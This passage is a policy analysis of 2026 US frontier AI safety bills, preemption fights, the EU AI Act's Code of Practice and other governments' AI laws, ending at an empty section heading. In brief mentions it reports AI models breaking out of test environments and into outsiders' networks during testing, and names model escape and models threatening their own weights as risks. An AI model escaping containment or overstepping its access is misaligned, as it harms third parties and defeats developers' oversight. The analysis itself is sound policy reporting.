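On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte's name was no longer on it, though Trahan says the two are still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the revision the least prescriptive of three serious bills now before Congress, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The other two are the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

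Also on November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They released draft text thirteen days later. Jacobs argued that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

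The draft would address that complaint by placing federal evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Depending on how the final text defines that liability, a company whose model broke into a stranger's network during a test, as happened several times in 2026, could owe damages without the victim having to prove that the test was careless.

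SAFE also goes further than the other bills to control the pace of AI development. CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to develop new models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would design their successors without people. No state law or White House pledge goes nearly this far. Under even the strictest pledges, a company agrees to monitor its models but can build them as fast as it likes.

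Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on private verifiers, but it would create a full licensing system under which no advanced model could go on sale without approval. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would formalize what the Trump administration already does, though no published rule currently requires developers to get the government's agreement before releasing a model.

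The table compares the main proposals. A dash marks a point on which coverage of the proposal gave no detail.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September | FRONTIER Act, November | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Energy Department | CAISI has a role | Commerce, through a new under secretary | — | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce, with powers for CAISI | New regulator in Commerce |
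| Who tests or assesses | Energy Department | Third-party auditors | Auditors and licensed verifiers | — | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verifiers |
| Power to block release | No release before testing | — | Emergency orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| License needed for a model | No | — | No, but large developers must register | — | No | No, but models must meet federal standards | Yes |
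| Liability and penalties | Fines of at least $1 million a day | Civil penalties | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Duty of care | — | Liability for models' unintended actions, and civil penalties | — |
| State laws | No preemption | Preempts laws on AI development for three years | Preempts laws on the same duties | Preempts | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |
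| Start | — | — | Rules in 180 days, frameworks and audits after a year | — | — | Emergency powers almost at once, most duties after 18 months | — |
| Sponsors | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Senators from both parties | 1 Democrat | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | 1 Democrat |
| Stage | Introduced in 2025 | Discussion draft, replaced in July | Introduced July 23 and sent to two committees | Draft under negotiation | Summary released November 19 | Discussion draft released December 2 | Introduced December 3 |

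Start dates matter more for these bills than for most laws. If Congress enacted both by July 1, 2027, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to have frameworks and audits a year later, but most of SAFE would not take effect until January 2029. Verification under FRONTIER could take longer still, because the largest companies would have a year from the day the first verifier able to take on a client receives its license. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE's delay its biggest problem. The emergency powers would cover some of the gap, but only for dangers that officials had already noticed.

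### Preemption as the main bargaining chip

Congress, unlike any state, can give AI companies a single set of rules for the whole country. Most federal negotiations since 2025 have been about what companies should accept in return.

The first attempts to preempt state AI laws offered states and safety advocates very little. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal safety rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. By that November, Republican leaders were trying again, possibly through the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed.

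President Trump then acted without Congress. In an order on December 11, 2025, he directed the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. There is no federal law on frontier AI for SB 53 to conflict with, so the task force would need another ground for challenging it, such as the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce.

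The administration could still put political pressure on the states. In early 2026 it told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's transparency bill. According to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*, this was its first intervention against a state bill since the order, and an odd target. A Republican had sponsored the bill, it was fairly mild, and its supporters presented it as a way to protect children.

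The order had also asked White House advisers to recommend a federal statute that would preempt conflicting state laws. They published their recommendations in March 2026. CSIS groups them with other policy documents that treat burdensome regulation as an obstacle to winning the AI race with China. That month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft that would write the December order into law and create a single federal rulebook, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026). Blackburn had led the move to strip the moratorium from the budget bill the year before, so she evidently objected to removing state laws without replacing them.

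The June and July House texts were the first detailed attempts at a trade. The Great American AI Act offered broad preemption with an expiry date. The FRONTIER Act offered narrower preemption, and its official summary mentions no expiry. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or verification, or incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, their protections for minors and control over their own purchasing. State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue under the federal law.

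The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive. Some of the bill's supporters wanted Congress to wait until the federal replacements were ready before displacing those laws. They had a good point, because the federal framework duty would start a year after enactment. If preemption began on the first day, a company could spend most of a year bound by neither version.

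By November, none of the leading bills (SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act) would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. For example, a pending Massachusetts bill would require outside evaluations every 120 days. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked that requirement, but SAFE would let Massachusetts impose it on top of the federal tests.

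It is harder to say how much has changed. Two of the three bills have only Democratic sponsors, and Obernolte, the Republican who negotiated the earlier trade, has not joined the version without preemption. Sponsors can draft whatever they like, but they will find out whether it is acceptable when they need Republican votes, and preemption is still the most valuable thing they can offer in return.

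### The Senate talks of September 2026

For about two weeks in September, a bipartisan Senate bill looked close. AI agents had been involved in a series of security incidents over the summer, whistleblowers had come forward, and several senators wanted to respond before the election.

**September 7 to 13.** On Thursday, September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. On Sunday, Schiff asked publicly whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he supported putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies and said legislation was needed to bind every company, including those that would not volunteer.

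**September 14 to 20.** The contents of the negotiators' draft came out on Monday. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. A statutory duty of care would settle the first question in a negligence case, whether the company owed a duty at all, but judges and juries would still have to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier model.

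The draft had to compete with other AI bills. Members had already introduced dozens in the two chambers, as Bullis (2026) noted that day in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Two of the senators most committed to AI legislation, Hawley and Blumenthal, wanted a vote on their own bill. They pressed congressional leaders for one on Tuesday, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

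On Wednesday, a large coalition, ranging from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, the coalition set out the least it would accept: the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards; independent audits should be mandatory; and Congress should set minimum standards that states could exceed. The signatories included the last condition because they opposed giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

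The third condition directly contradicted the draft. The first was at least in tension with it, because a duty of care requires companies to be careful but mostly lets them decide how. An agency that writes standards can instead specify in advance which tests a model must pass.

**September 21 to 27.** The week when the bill might have appeared had passed. On Wednesday, September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, presented a far more radical proposal, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This added a dispute about the purpose of a law, because the negotiators wanted a power to stop individual unsafe models and Sanders wanted to stop a whole line of development.

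**September 28 to October 4.** On Tuesday, President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Senators who were reluctant to legislate could now cite the pledge as a reason not to.

The Senate effort stalled without any single vote or announcement ending it. The clearest sign is that the negotiators' draft was missing from the list of serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues made in December. The public record shows disagreements over state laws, who should set the standards, whether the Energy Department or independent monitors should inspect the companies, and whether to regulate superintelligence or ban it. Preemption looks the hardest of these to compromise on. Senators could have combined government tests with independent monitors, but a federal law would have to either override a stronger state law or leave it in force.

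A few weeks later, Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill of its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would preempt some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results.

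Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. The criticism has some force, because in June the Commerce Department stopped two models without showing any risk on the scale set in the draft. But the July FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, and it also blocks other federal routes to stopping a release. Its advantages over the draft are that it also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and requires verifiers to have a license.

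### Where the bills stand in early December

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act exactly a month before that date, so he can hardly have expected it to pass this year. The SAFE sponsors released an outline instead of introducing a bill, and Beyer said at the time that they were still seeking comments on the text. These documents are best read as opening positions for the next Congress.

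Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the members who wrote the three leading bills will be in the majority. But a contested bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto it. None of the three has a Republican sponsor in the Senate. Hawley is an obvious person to ask to sponsor one, since he has wanted mandatory testing for more than a year. House Republicans have shown some interest too. Moran, who co-sponsored the kill switch bill, argued in Transformer's December series on the 2028 election that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

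The sponsors also have to get their bills through committee, and more than one committee can have jurisdiction. When Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the House referred it to Energy and Commerce and to Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Energy and Commerce oversees interstate commerce, which the bill regulates. The Science Committee oversees NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. The Speaker decides how long the second committee can keep a bill, but both committees can rewrite the parts in their jurisdiction.

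The newer bills could make this overlap worse. SAFE's liability rules would probably bring in the Judiciary Committee, which handles legislation on civil lawsuits. Moving the tests to the Energy Department, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose, would strengthen the claims of the committees that oversee that department. Choosing a regulator therefore also determines which members of Congress will supervise it, and committee chairs seldom give up that authority willingly. Trahan is the best placed of the House sponsors because she sits on Energy and Commerce and will be in its majority, but she will still need its next chair to schedule her bill.

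## What the European Union and other governments did with their promises

The European Union already has the kind of law the US Congress is still drafting. Its AI Act, enacted in June 2024, places duties on the developers of the most capable models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Britain, Canada, South Korea, Japan and China also made promises about advanced AI, with very different results.

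### A short statute, then a long code

In July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days as president of the European Commission. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year late. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating when chatbots became popular, and had to add rules for general-purpose models in a hurry. CSIS recounts that negotiators for the member governments were reluctant to put any duties on frontier developers. The compromise was to write the duties broadly and leave the details to a code of practice.

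The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Developers of smaller general-purpose models need only keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. In May 2026, Epoch AI listed about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, in addition to the three above California's threshold. On those figures, the EU's strictest tier covered about six times as many models as California's.

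The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code. They produced three drafts. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 354 responses to the survey on the first draft and 336 to the survey on the second. The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties began to apply.

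Because the AI Act had already set four duties, companies lobbying over the Code could weaken its measures but could not remove the duties behind them. Those duties would have applied even if the talks had collapsed, and CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office could then have written the detailed rules itself. By contrast, when opponents defeat a bill in Congress or a state legislature, none of its duties take effect.

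### What the Code adds to the Act

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* contains ten commitments, which turn the Act's four duties into much more specific measures.

| Duty in the Act | Main measures in the Code |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Use state-of-the-art tests, some of them open-ended; give testers enough time, usually at least 20 business days, and access where appropriate to a version with few safeguards; bring in outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
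| Assess and mitigate risks | Cover at least weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation; set risk criteria in advance; proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
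| Maintain cybersecurity | Keep a register of every copy of the model weights, encrypt them, limit who can reach them and guard against insiders, including the model itself |

For each of the four listed risks, a company defines tiers of capability that it can measure. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do now, and the company estimates when one of its models will reach that tier. Before release, it tests the model and compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. By the time the model goes on sale, the company normally gives the AI Office a report justifying its decision. For its most capable models, it usually has to update that report at least every six months.

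The Seoul signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The Code contains much the same rule. Companies still choose their tiers, but they have to justify them to a regulator with powers under the Act, so the Code's rule is the nearest thing to an enforceable version of the Seoul promise. The regulator still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several advocacy groups and researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results for itself.

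The security measures are unusually concrete. A company must plan for outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This is a minimum, since a foreign intelligence service could easily exceed it. Companies must also consider any other attackers they expect.

The Code also covers incidents that California's SB 53 does not. A signatory whose model weights are stolen must report the theft within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

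### What a signature changes

Signing is voluntary, and a company can withdraw at any time. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. A company that does not sign can defend its own measures by comparing them one by one with the Code's, but it can expect more requests for information and for access to its models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time at the start to put all the measures in place.

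The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the Code covers. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk, and many signatories are smaller firms that probably have none. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are a better guide. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI accepted the safety chapter, but Meta and Nvidia have not signed the Code. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed it either.

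Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, at least on outside evaluation.

### How outside evaluation became conditional

The Act requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them choose between internal and external testing. The Code's drafters therefore had to decide whether a voluntary document meant to explain the Act could set a stricter standard than the Act did.

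The rules on outside assessment changed from draft to draft. Under the second draft, companies would have used outside assessors before release only in the remaining cases that a decision tree identified. Companies had feared that compulsory assessment would amount to government approval of each model, and the text stated explicitly that it would not. Groups worried about catastrophic risk wanted the assessments to be mandatory, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

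The third draft, in March 2025, moved toward them by making outside assessment a separate commitment. Companies had to obtain an assessment before release unless they could deem the model "sufficiently safe". Neither side was satisfied. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organization, objected that companies could avoid the requirement by citing their internal expertise or a similar model that had already been assessed. The think tank interface wanted outside assessment by default, exempting only companies that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor (interface's *Position Statement*).

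Microsoft wanted the requirement removed. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it argued that the Code should merely encourage outside assessment, and only when the model posed new risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find someone qualified. A developer with a large safety team would almost never lack that expertise. Microsoft's stronger argument was that few outside experts could assess these risks and that there were no settled standards for judging their work. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on April 8, 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025).

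The final text keeps outside evaluation as the default, with two exceptions. One, which closely resembles interface's proposal, lets a company go ahead without an outside evaluator if it searches early for a qualified one, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

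The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that went through the full assessment, or one that was on sale before the Code came out, provided there is no reason to think it unsafe. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. A company could probably skip outside evaluation for a cheaper, slightly weaker version of last year's flagship, but it could not do so under this exception for a much stronger model.

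The exceptions are therefore narrower than they first appear. The search rule has a weakness, though, because the company decides whether candidates are adequately qualified, and a company that would rather test alone has little reason to judge them generously. It must still explain to the AI Office why it used no evaluator.

The final text moved outside evaluation, a separate commitment in the third draft, to an appendix, but it has no exemption for companies with enough internal expertise. It also protects outsiders who study models after release. Signatories must give some of them free access, may not retaliate against them for good-faith testing, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

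Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of using "structural advantages" to weaken the Code. The drafters did hold special workshops for model developers. But industry made up only about a fifth of the participants, and Microsoft did not get what it asked for on outside evaluation.

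### How much of the Code companies already followed

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most detailed comparison. The researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and reports on new models, for passages matching each safety measure in the code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

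CSIS reads this as a great deal of alignment between the Code and industry practice. That is fair if it means that the drafters did not invent most of their measures. The finding does not show that companies were already complying, and the researchers did not claim that it did. Five companies out of more than a dozen are a minority, and a relevant passage can fall well short of what a measure requires. For example, the statement "we work with external experts" would be relevant to outside evaluation even if the experts had only two days with a heavily safeguarded version of the model. The study also used the third draft, so it could not test the final wording.

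Later evidence suggests that the gap was partly a lack of precision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision. All five companies except Meta have committed under the Code to provide measurable tiers and named responsibilities. Companies could have given the missing parts to the AI Office in private, since the public gets only summaries.

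The Code has also become a standard for assessing companies that never signed it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight developers' documents with the Code's measures. It listed safety frameworks for the five Western companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### What governments promised at Bletchley

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada, South Korea, Japan and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit on November 1, 2023. They agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also promised to work together on understanding the risks and on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries".

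None of them promised to pass a law. A policy can be a statute, a testing institute or voluntary guidance, and the declaration expressly allowed for different national approaches. A government that has only funded research can plausibly claim to have kept its word. Any promise to legislate has to come from another source, usually a manifesto, a government program or a bill.

| Government | Promise | Instrument | Stage reached | What decided the outcome |
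|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Von der Leyen's pledge of AI legislation, July 2019 | AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Legislators agreed on broad duties and postponed the details |
| Britain | Labour manifesto and King's Speech, June and July 2024 | A planned frontier AI bill | No government bill published by the end of 2025 | Ministers waited for Washington and widened the plan |
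| Canada | Government bill, June 2022 | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed on January 6, 2025 | Slow committee work, then the end of the session |
| South Korea | Government support for a basic AI law, before and after the May 2024 summit | AI Basic Act | In force since January 22, 2026, with a grace period on fines | Parties merged their bills and tied the rules to support for industry |
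| Japan | G7 code of conduct for advanced AI, October 2023 | AI Promotion Act | In force since 2025, without penalties | The government preferred guidance to sanctions |
| China | AI law listed in the State Council's legislative plan, 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI, and guidance on severe risks | Measures in force since August 2023; no general AI law by the end of 2025 | Regulators could act on content without a new statute |

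### Britain's missing bill

Labour's election manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new Labour government softened that promise in the King's Speech of July 17, which set out its plans for Parliament. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but its list of bills for the session did not include one on AI.

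In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, said that legislation would come the following year. Ministers had in mind a short bill that would have made companies' voluntary testing agreements with the government's AI Safety Institute legally binding and given the institute more independence.

*The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in step with the new Trump administration, which opposed AI regulation. In June the paper reported that Kyle now planned a broader bill, which would also cover copyright and would have to wait for the next King's Speech. In July 2025, a year after the original promise, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) noted that Britain had still passed no regulation on frontier AI. By the end of that year, the government had not published a bill.

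Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, reintroduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in March 2025. It would have set up an AI authority, but private members' bills like this one seldom become law without government support.

The US government's attitude looks like the main obstacle, because it explains the first delay, which came when the plan was still narrow. Adding copyright probably made the bill harder to pass, because copyright sets musicians, authors and publishers against the technology industry, while a bill about a handful of frontier developers has few natural opponents in Britain.

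Ministers may also have felt less urgency because the institute was doing well without a law. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter cited it as a model for hiring, noting that it had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it "does not even have regulation to enforce". But companies that give access voluntarily can also withdraw it, and the short bill would have prevented that.

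### How Canada's act died

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 but did not get it passed. The act was part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law for businesses. It would have covered "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the government to define most of that term later by regulation. Companies couldn't tell whether the act would apply to them, and critics objected that the government was asking Parliament to approve a law without knowing its scope.

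ChatGPT appeared five months later. The government responded in 2023 by proposing amendments with duties for general-purpose systems, and it published a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI to apply until the act took effect. The House of Commons had sent C-27 to its industry committee that April. The committee heard from many witnesses and then made little progress on the clauses.

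On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament would be prorogued. Prorogation ends the session and, with it, any government bills that have not passed, including C-27, which was still in committee.

Prorogation was the immediate cause, but the bill had been before Parliament for more than two and a half years. Much of the delay came from combining it with privacy law, because a dispute over one part held up the other. The next government, under Mark Carney, did not rush to revive it. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said in June 2025 that the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits.

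Canada has since turned to an international proposal, a Technology Stability Board for AI. According to Uuk, the groups behind the open letter on the AI Act want the EU to support the proposal.

### South Korea's small fines

South Korea also had a political crisis, but its National Assembly still passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. An earlier version had lapsed in May 2024 when the previous Assembly's term ended, and members of the new one merged 19 proposals into a single bill. The parties agreed on little else that month. They could agree on the act partly because much of it promotes the industry, with support for data centers, training data and small companies.

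The act's few duties on severe risk apply to developers of systems above a computing threshold. They must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. A government decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Other parts of the act affect many more businesses but have little to do with catastrophe. They cover AI in areas such as health care and hiring, or require companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI.

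The act took effect on January 22, 2026, but the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, so no company should be fined before late January 2027. Even then, a developer that neglects the safety duties would first receive an order to correct the problem and could be fined only for ignoring that order.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU's is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million in the EU, 30,000 times the Korean maximum. A large company will care more about its reputation and its relations with the Korean ministry than about the Korean fine.

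### Japan and China

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which Parliament passed in May 2025, creates no penalties. It calls for companies to cooperate with government policy, and it lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI, give guidance and publicize what it finds. It doesn't require frontier developers to test for dangerous capabilities or publish a safety framework. For severe risks, Japan relies on voluntary commitments such as the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed to in 2023, when Japan chaired the group.

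China has stricter binding rules than either neighbor, but they mostly concern other dangers. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, developers whose public generative AI services could influence opinion or mobilize people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues explain that passing includes showing that a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. In form, this is closer to a licensing system than anything in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. However, a model could pass without anyone checking whether it can help make a biological weapon.

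In China, severe AI risks appear mainly in non-binding documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but only as guidance. A recommended technical standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk, most of them about content, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights. The Cybersecurity Law, amended in October 2025, is binding, but it mentions monitoring and assessing AI risks only in general terms.

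Chinese leaders seem to take catastrophe seriously. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and that April President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems. The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Zhang and colleagues recommend the more limited step of requiring frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks. Regulators could add those tests to the assessment that models must already pass before release, without waiting for a new statute.

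## Why companies and politicians advance or stall a safety law

An AI company that expects a safety law can oppose it, support it, or voluntarily do part of what the law would require, hoping that legislators lose interest. Politicians can push a bill, block it, or wait for a better moment. Ordinary incentives explain much of what both groups did in 2025 and 2026, including some of the companies' support for laws that regulate them.

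### When a pledge pays for itself

The standard economic account comes from research on pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that citizens will campaign for a law only if they expect it to be worth more to them than the time and money the campaign takes. Companies can therefore head off a law by voluntarily cleaning up just enough that the remaining improvement is no longer worth campaigning for.

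Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to a citizens' group and winning it would cost the group $6 million, so the group would campaign for it. If companies voluntarily delivered half the benefit, the law would add only $5 million. The group would then not campaign, and the companies would avoid the law.

From the company's side, a simplified version of the theory is that a pledge pays when

(chance of a law without the pledge − chance with the pledge) × cost of the law > cost of the pledge

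Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would cost a company $400 million and a pledge would cost it $25 million. If the pledge cuts the chance of a law from 30% to 20%, it saves an expected $40 million and is worth making. If it cuts the chance only to 25%, it saves an expected $20 million, less than it costs. The company breaks even if the pledge cuts the chance by 6.25 percentage points.

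A pledge is worth little to a company when a law is unlikely. If the chance of a law were only 5%, even a pledge that eliminated it would save just $20 million. The theory therefore predicts more voluntary action when the threat of regulation grows, and Maxwell and colleagues found this for toxic chemicals. Companies cut their toxic releases when membership in conservation groups, the study's measure of political pressure, rose.

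The theory also helps explain why companies so often make pledges jointly. Each company pays for its own pledge, but the whole industry benefits if legislators lose interest. In the example, a company that pledged alone might lower the chance of a law by only two points, spending $25 million to save $8 million. If six companies pledged together and lowered it by ten points, each would come out ahead. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical manufacturers' association required every member to join its safety program, Responsible Care. One of the program's main aims was to forestall government intervention, according to *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), a Cato Institute article by Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists.

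Lyon thinks the public is unlikely to lose from such arrangements, because citizens who find the voluntary effort inadequate can still campaign for a law. This argument is weaker for AI, because outsiders can't check most of what AI companies promised in the September 2026 accord, whereas anyone with the right equipment can measure the pollution in a river. A pledge that nobody can check may calm the public without benefiting it much. Lyon's argument also assumes that citizens will have time to seek stronger measures later.

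A pledge can also change what a law contains. In the example, the company without a pledge faced a 30% chance of a law that would cost it $400 million, an expected loss of $120 million. Suppose the pledge raises the chance of a law to 40%, because legislators can copy rules that companies already follow, but the resulting law is milder and costs only $150 million. The expected loss falls to $60 million. The company saves twice what the pledge cost, even though the pledge made a law more likely.

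### Why a company may want a law

In 1988, after new evidence that chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, the chemical company DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later, governments tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone, to require a complete phase-out. Lyon argues that DuPont's promise helped persuade governments by showing that a phase-out was affordable. DuPont gained more than anyone else from the stricter treaty, because it was far ahead in making substitutes.

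A careful AI company could be in a similar position. Suppose it spends $30 million a year on safety tests and its main rival spends nothing. A law requiring the tests might cost the careful company another $2 million in paperwork, but it would cost the rival $32 million. The careful company would lose a little money and most of its disadvantage. (These numbers are invented too.)

Companies may also want one federal law in place of many state laws. The Next Web (2026) describes a single national framework as the industry's central demand. Such a company might accept a federal law stricter than any existing state law if complying with it cost less than complying with a dozen different state laws.

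The third possible benefit is protection from lawsuits. A statute can define what counts as adequate care or limit who may sue. Illinois legislators, for example, specified that private citizens could not sue under SB 315. But a statute can also create new liability, as the federal SAFE Act would for harm that models do to outsiders. A company worried about lawsuits could reasonably support SB 315 and oppose the SAFE Act.

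### What the companies supported and opposed

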